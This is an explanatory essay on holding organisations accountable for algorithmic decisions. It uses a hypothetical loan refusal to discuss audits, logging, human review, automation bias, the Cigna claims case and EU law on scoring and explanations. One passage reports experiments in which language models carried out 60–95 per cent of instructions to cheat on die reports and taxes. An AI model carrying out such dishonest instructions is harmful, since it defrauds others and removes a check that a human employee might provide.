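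FunnelAudit, the September 2026 method that explained the missing *Mary Poppins*, involves rerunning the system to try to identify the cause of a disputed result. Li and colleagues begin with an "accountability contract", in which a forum fixes the terms of the inquiry: the result in dispute, the controls open to question, the owner of each control, the alternative to each control, and the later steps that must run again. In their recommender systems, a control is usually one of the nine components that propose items, and the alternative is to switch it off.

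The program then runs every combination. Nine components that can each be on or off give 2⁹ = 512 versions of the system. One of the three designs also had a rule limiting how many items each component could propose, and including it as a tenth control doubled the number to 1,024. The program uses the results to calculate each control's degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The component in the *Mary Poppins* case became decisive only after three others were off, so it scores 1/4. The program also saves the runs just before and after the decisive change so that others can check them.

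Li and colleagues tested the method on data about films, beauty products and online shopping. Depending on the data and the design, 4 to 16 per cent of cases had at least one responsible control. Every item that made a user's list had a responsible control, because switching off all the components removes the item. Only 2 to 10 per cent of the items left off the list had one. No permitted combination of changes would have put the rest on the list, perhaps because of something outside the contract, such as the model that ranked the proposals. A complaint like Marta's is also about being left out, and this audit could not identify an owner for most such complaints.

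Small changes to a system can alter which of its components are responsible for a decision. In at most 2.4 per cent of cases, replacing one method of combining the proposals with another changed whether an item appeared. Yet for items that both methods left out, the sets of responsible components differed by 21 to 54 per cent, on a scale where 0 means identical sets and 100 means no overlap.

Simpler scores were a poor substitute. The Shapley–Shubik score averages a control's effect over every order in which the controls could be changed. Among omitted items that had a responsible control, the control with the highest score was responsible in only 25 to 61 per cent of cases.

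The calculations appear reliable, since a separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes it checked. But Li and colleagues reconstructed the recommender systems from public data and had to invent the owners, so no real employee or forum took part. The method also quickly becomes impractical because each extra on-off control doubles the number of runs. Thirty controls would require more than a billion runs.

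The alternative that the contract permits can also determine the audit's result. Suppose Marta's bank refused her because her score of 23 was above its cut-off of 20 per cent, and it now audits that cut-off. If the permitted alternative is 25 per cent, the cut-off was decisive, because she would have passed. If the alternative is 22 per cent, she would have been refused anyway, and the credit-risk manager appears to have made no difference. The manager should therefore not write the contract.

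### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The city's law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Audits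 may omit some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the omission is made public.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the most detailed check of whether employers obeyed Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both.

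The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them is covered, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The study uses the term "null compliance" for when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have published one. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so other employers may behave differently.

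The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination. The city can fine employers at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

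The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

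Even a perfect audit under this law would not explain an individual rejection. An applicant could learn that a tool selects women three-quarters as often as men, but not her own score, which version of the tool produced it, or who acted on it.

### Records written to protect the writer

People who expect a regulator to read their records may write formulaic statements, as TSB's executives did, or withhold unfavourable results, as some New York employers did. A bank could fill its log with phrases such as "reviewed in line with policy" and appear more careful than one that admits its doubts.

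This is a good reason to rely less on people's accounts of their own decisions. Before anyone knows Marta will complain, software can save her form and the numbers the model received. A reviewer can then rerun the model and check the bank's explanation against the result. The reviewer should also choose which refusals to examine, since the bank would choose the ones it could most easily defend. These checks can't show whether a stated reason is true. If the credit-risk manager writes that the cut-off was chosen "to protect vulnerable borrowers" when the real aim was profit, the software will save the false reason.

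The threat of liability can make employers less candid. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a promise that employers will not face liability because of audits they publish under a local law. Such a promise would probably lead employers to publish more unfavourable results, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of evidence. A regulator could reduce that risk by protecting only employers that publish promptly and fix the problem.

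### Records nobody can read

A complete log may contain millions of entries. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters, whether a company overloads the reader deliberately or has not considered what the reader needs. Ojewale and colleagues want software to summarise the entries and flag anomalies, but someone then has to check the software.

For a single complaint, how well the log's entries connect matters more than how many there are. Marta's reviewer needs one decision entry and the records of one model version, however many other applicants the bank has refused. Someone investigating whether the bank mistreats self-employed people in general would need thousands of entries, but could compare the same few fields in each.

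The greater danger is that nobody will know what the fields mean. Tallam distinguishes missing and ambiguous evidence from evidence that has become unreadable because nobody can piece the surviving records together into a single action. The argument is conceptual, with no figures on how often this happens, but it suggests a practical test. A later reader should be able to establish on whose behalf the system acted, who authorised it, which version ran, and what it decided, without relying on the memories of the people involved. They should also be able to tell which evidence the system used, which was available but unused, and which it could not reach. If Marta had attached a trade licence showing her eleven years of work, the record should show that the bank had the licence but the model never received the figure.

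A bank could test its records before anyone complains by picking an old refusal at random, giving the records to an employee from another department, and asking for an explanation of the decision by the end of the day. If that person has to phone the analyst to find out what a zero means, the records are inadequate. The bank should repeat the test every year, because the analyst will eventually leave and the records will have to make sense without them.

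## Does a human reviewer make a decision answerable?

Good records let someone explain Marta's refusal afterwards. Many organisations also try to prevent such mistakes by having a person approve each output before anyone acts on it, and some laws give people a right to this kind of review. Marta's bank had this safeguard, since its loan officer could override the model.

### What would the reviewer need?

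The approval is meaningful only if the officer has time to examine the application, information that could reveal a mistake, and enough competence to recognise one. The officer also needs the authority to refuse, and must not suffer for using it.

Marta's officer had the authority but lacked the information, because the screen did not show that the model had scored Marta as having spent zero months in her job. Even an officer with no training in statistics might have questioned that figure for a working electrician and phoned her. An extra hour with the file might have changed nothing if the figure was still missing.

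Officers can be penalised for overriding a model's recommendation even when there is no official penalty. Suppose an officer can accept a recommendation with one click, but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to override it. An officer with forty applications to finish by the evening has a good reason to accept. Approving a loan against the model's advice is also riskier for the officer than refusing one, because somebody will ask why if the borrower defaults. Nobody finds out when a loan is wrongly refused, so even years of experience may not teach an officer which refusals are mistakes.

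### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how officials should supervise algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Meaningful review in this sense needs someone who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

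Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the job the policies give them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, governments feel safe adopting faulty algorithms, and agencies and vendors can shift the blame for errors to front-line staff.

Part of the problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. But people can also reject good advice. In the experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. The paper's figures imply that the advice was right three times out of four, so 1,000 typical decisions would look like this:

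| | Advice accepted | Advice overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 542 | 208 | 750 |
| Advice wrong | 153 | 97 | 250 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

The participants were right 639 times, assuming every override of wrong advice produced the right answer, but would have been right 750 times if they had accepted all the AI's advice. Richer interfaces made them accept more of the advice, whether or not it was correct. From the plainest interface to the richest, the share of correct advice they accepted rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. Their overall accuracy improved because most of the advice was correct. A bank that judged its reviewers on accuracy alone would therefore have counted the richest interface as a success, even though it made them worse at catching errors.

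Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

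Other studies report much smaller effects. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. They also corrected 29 mistakes by following good advice. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so 7 per cent is not the rate at which experts gave in to bad advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

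The effort of making a correction also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to do extra work whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught errors more reliably. A bank could easily apply the first finding by making it as easy to refuse a recommendation as to accept it. The finding about sceptics is harder to apply, because a bank that hired only people who distrust its models might get many needless overrides.

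Some designs for human review may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, by Green and Chen, on decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score were no more accurate than those who did not, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

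Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds across research on oversight. A loan officer who knows the local trades might do better than an online volunteer, but might also do worse, because errors are rarer in real work than in experiments that plant them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes in its workshop instructions that organisations use only systems that perform very well, which makes the remaining errors hard to spot.

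Even a careful reviewer can check only the cases they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to people. If a bank sent officers only the applications that scored close to the 20 per cent cut-off, no officer would see an application whose score a blank field had raised to 35 per cent.

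Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. Marta's bank could test its loan officers cheaply with planted errors, just as it could test its validators.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which flags claims where the treatment doesn't match the patient's diagnosis. A doctor could then sign off on many rejections at once without opening any patient's file. For example, a doctor who spent one minute on a batch of fifty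 claims would average 1.2 seconds per claim.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that the company's doctors used PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025), the company denies that its decisions on these patients' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna has said publicly that the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and that nobody is refused care because the review takes place after treatment.

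Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' direct claim for benefits. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

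In late summer 2026 the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage, and no court had yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. A further *Joint Stipulation* (2026), of 24 August, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the parties would question its witnesses jointly with the parties to a similar class action in Connecticut.

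Speed alone does not prove that a review was worthless. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, matching the test and diagnosis codes may require no medical judgement, and a doctor's signature adds nothing. The insurer could then say that it applied a rule and name the person who maintains the list of codes. But if the insurer has promised patients a doctor's judgement, the signature makes it look as though they received it. An outsider could detect this problem from the system's log by checking how long each reviewer had the patient's file open and how often they disagreed with the recommendation.

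### The nearest human

A reviewer who cannot catch mistakes may still take the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Early headlines blamed human error. The managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen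 not to shut down the reactor.

In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching automated systems fly, so they had little practice for an emergency.

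Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The display showed that no dose had been delivered. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

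Elish expected self-driving cars to produce more such cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Soon afterwards, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

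The enforcement cases against AXA Rosenberg and Aegon went differently, since the SEC charged neither the programmers nor the analyst whose formulas were wrong. But Elish studied public perceptions of blame, which can differ from what a court or regulator decides, and the programmers and analyst built the models rather than standing between a model and the people it harmed. A loan officer is closer to Elish's operators. An executive who wanted to protect the model could say that it only made a recommendation and that an employee made the decision. The log would support this, because it shows that the officer could have overridden the model and didn't.

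### Does an algorithm make it easier to avoid blame?

Experiments suggest that the public is more forgiving when a machine decides. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they did not attribute prejudice to the algorithm. Software has no prejudiced motives, but its discrimination harms rejected applicants just as much, and the company can still explain why it chose the software, its training data and its target.

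People may also behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, describe 13 experiments. In one, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and earned a cent for every point reported, so they could profit by exaggerating. The share who stayed honest depended on how they made the report:

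| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A forum can question someone who writes the plain instruction "report every 2 as a 6", but someone who turns a dial towards profit can claim not to have known what the machine would do. The stakes in the study were a few cents, so the percentages may not carry over to a bank, but the comparison is a good reason to ask managers for more than a target. A head of lending who writes "reduce losses" should also write down which ways of reducing them are off limits.

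Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine helpers. Across the die task and another about evading tax, people followed about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models followed about 60 to 95 per cent. Newer systems have replaced all four models in the study, so the model figures may be out of date. The human figure matters because an organisation that automates a step can lose an employee who might refuse an improper request and could later tell an investigator about it.

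Companies have not agreed on whom to blame when their AI systems fail, according to surveys published in 2026, many of them from businesses with something to sell. 8x8, which sells communications software, found that 52 per cent of technology leaders hold the chief information officer (CIO) accountable for AI agents' errors, even when someone else controls the agents (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*). In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds of the CIOs and chief technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*). Healthcare leaders surveyed by ABBYY, a software company, were divided over who is responsible (Pennic, 2026, *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible*). Managers in a study from the Wharton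 business school also considered it unclear who is to blame (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*).

Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, describes a survey by the security advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search that asked chief information security officers (CISOs) which executive was mainly accountable for governing AI.

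| Company's annual revenue | CISOs asked | Most common answer | Share naming the CISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%) | 26% |
| $1–10 billion | 192 | CIO (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

Between 15 and 19 per cent said that no single executive was accountable. In the largest companies, only about three more respondents gave the most common answer than named the CIO. Security chiefs worry that they will become scapegoats for incidents they cannot prevent, and experts in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) want security chiefs' authority to match their accountability. The executives in IBM's survey seem to have the same complaint as Elish's operators, although a CIO can usually do more about it than a loan officer.

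### Does expecting to answer improve judgement?

Perhaps the loan officer would review applications more carefully if someone were going to ask about them. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades, and Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People are most likely to think self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

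Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) helps explain why. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view, which saves effort. People who have already committed themselves look for arguments to defend what they did. People who have made no commitment and don't know the audience's view think in more complex ways. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of advertising agency staff, found a similar tendency to conform outside the laboratory. Having to answer to others could lead staff to emphasise information those people would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

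Marta's loan officer probably knows that the bank wants fewer bad loans and no delays. Any question asked after the officer clicks "refuse" is about a decision already made. Under these conditions, holding the officer more accountable could make them follow the model more closely, because "I followed the recommendation" is the easiest answer to defend.

The bank could change this by changing whether the officer answers for how well the decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it, such as what they looked at and which doubts they checked (process accountability). Experiments have tended to favour process accountability, although *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also notes blind spots in that research. For refused loans, the bank has little choice but to use process accountability, since it cannot observe the outcome. But process accountability can be reduced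 to completing a form, like the nearly identical assurances at TSB. To reduce that risk, a reviewer from another department could pick a few accepted and overridden recommendations at random each week and ask the officer about the evidence without revealing which answer they prefer.

Accountability can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid does not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow the aid despite evidence that it is wrong. Participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. So an officer who is accountable for how many applications they process per hour may not become more vigilant.

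Recent experiments that offered people money instead of giving them an audience had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they did not know an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, overrode it more and gave more correct answers, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. Beck and colleagues found that bonuses had no consistent effect on people checking emissions figures. A bonus rewards a correct answer but doesn't require anyone to explain it, so neither result shows how reviewers would behave in front of a good forum.

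### Reviewing failures without blame

Software engineers often handle failures differently, by promising not to blame anyone. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described how engineers involved in an accident give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed at the time, without fear of punishment. The reasoning is that a frightened engineer will leave out details the company needs to prevent the next accident. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends a similar practice. Both are accounts by practitioners, and neither compares companies that use the method with companies that punish mistakes.

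Psychology gives some support to blame-free reviews. Tetlock told Government Executive that people think better when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done, and a blame-free review is meant to remove that pressure. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a page by practitioners, goes further, arguing that ordinary investigations after an incident produce accounts "optimised for survival rather than truth". That is a plausible extension of Tetlock's experiments, which were about how people form and defend judgements rather than how they report accidents.

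A review without blame keeps much of accountability as Bovens defines it, even though the engineer faces no consequences. The engineer still has to explain their conduct to colleagues who can question and judge it, and the company can still face a regulator or a court. The promise not to blame also needs limits. A blame-free review would have suited the AXA Rosenberg programmers who made the scaling error, but not Rosenberg, who concealed it.

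In such a review at Marta's bank, the analyst could say, "I filled the blanks with zeros because the software wouldn't run", and the loan officer could say that the screen never showed the figure. The bank would then know to correct the rule, redesign the screen and look for other self-employed applicants it had wrongly refused. Each task needs a deadline and a person responsible for it. If the head of consumer lending agrees to contact the refused applicants and never does, the bank can hold that person to account without breaking its promise to the analyst.

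## What can the affected person demand, and from whom?

Marta's bank built its own model, so everyone who could explain the refusal worked for the same organisation. Many companies buy their models instead. Suppose the bank had sent her form to a vendor, whose software replaced the blank with a zero and returned a score of 23 per cent. The bank then applied its 20 per cent cut-off, and the loan officer accepted the recommendation. When Marta complains, the bank can truthfully say that it didn't calculate her score, and the vendor that refusing the loan was the bank's decision.

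| What Marta needs to know | Does the bank know? | Does the vendor know? |
|---|---|---|
| Her form had a blank field | Yes | Yes |
| The blank became a zero | No | Yes |
| A short time in a job raises the score | Perhaps, in general terms | Yes |
| The cut-off was 20 per cent | Yes | Only if the bank told it |
| Officers rarely override the score | Yes | No |

Regulators expect banks to validate the models they buy, but a validation report doesn't explain an individual applicant's score. Marta has to get her answer from two companies, and she has no contract with either.

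### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

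This seems to do little for Marta. A loan officer approved the refusal, so the bank can deny that the decision was solely automated. Data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement, but she would have to show that the officer's involvement was token. The vendor can deny that it made any decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took that position against a woman known in court as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

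The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It held that "decision" in Article 22 covers calculating the probability that someone will repay. The article's other conditions were also met. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically, and the effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

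The judges were also concerned that people in Marta's position would otherwise have a right to an explanation that neither company had to honour. If only the lender made a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the national rules covered the use of a score but not its calculation.

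Under this ruling, Marta can pursue the vendor directly, and the vendor cannot use the loan officer's click as a defence. But her claim depends on how often the bank's officers reverse the refusals that the score recommends. If they reverse 4 in every 1,000, the score clearly determines the outcome. If they reverse 300, the vendor can argue that its score is one consideration among several. The CJEU set no percentage, and Marta cannot see the bank's reversal rate, so she may need the bank's records of reversals to establish a right against the vendor. Her position is also less certain if the bank builds the model itself, because the ruling concerned a case with three parties.

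### What counts as an explanation?

Another credit case, from Austria, settled much of what such a company has to tell people. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't afford it. In February 2025 the CJEU decided that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

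The full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, shows why CK was dissatisfied with the information she had received. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, but the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

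The CJEU instead held that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in plain language, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

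For Marta, such an explanation could be a single sentence: "If we had recorded 132 months in your current job instead of 0, your score would have been 14 per cent, and the bank's limit is 20." The vendor knows what the score would have been, and the bank knows the limit.

A company could also choose a less revealing comparison, such as "If you had asked for €3,000, you would have passed." That might be equally true, but Marta would never learn about the zero. She would do better to start with a simpler right, which Article 15 of the GDPR gives to everyone, to request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. This right applies whether or not a machine made the decision, and it covers data the company generated itself, such as a score. If the vendor has kept the inputs, Marta can find the zero in the copy and demand a correction. The bank would not have to give her the loan,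 but it would have no good reason to keep relying on the old score.

Companies can still claim that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In CK's case the CJEU held that they must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access when it would endanger a business secret. This is a sensible compromise because the company no longer judges its own secrecy claim, and competitors still don't see the formula.

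CK's experience also shows how slowly such rights can work. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and the decision became final. Vienna's city authorities then refused to enforce it, saying the company had already told her enough, although it had provided nothing further since the ruling. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court's.

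The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a wider package. The changes were still being negotiated in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

### The vendor's duties and the bank's

The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants as high-risk uses, so the vendor and the bank will both have duties.

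| | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the bank) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test on suitable data, and look for bias | Make sure that any inputs it controls are relevant and representative |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
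| Information | Tell the bank how accurate the system is and where it may fail | Tell applicants that it is using such a system |
| Before use | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights |

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment and recruitment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. White & Case explains that the delay was meant to give businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which were unfinished.

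Some systems may never come under these rules. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor could release a credit model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and remain exempt indefinitely. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

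Article 86 of the Act also provides a right to an explanation. A person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, so the loan officer's involvement would not matter. But it gives Marta a claim only against the bank, which has to get the answer from the vendor. She also may not be able to use it yet. Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, since the 2026 amendments left it unchanged, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

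### Can she claim compensation?

If another lender charged Marta €600 more in interest, she won't recover that money by getting an explanation. The most obvious EU law for a faulty product is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. The maker of a faulty component can also be liable.

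Because the manufacturer has all the evidence, the directive lets a claimant who can show that a claim is plausible ask the court to order disclosure. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove.

None of this helps Marta, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover financial loss alone or discrimination. A patient injured because a diagnostic program missed a tumour could use these provisions, but a rejected borrower or job applicant could not.

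The AI Liability Directive, a second proposal, which the Commission made in 2022, would have come closer to addressing Marta's problem. People suing over someone's fault could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the fault had led to the system's output. Marta would still have needed a national law that recognised her loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement.

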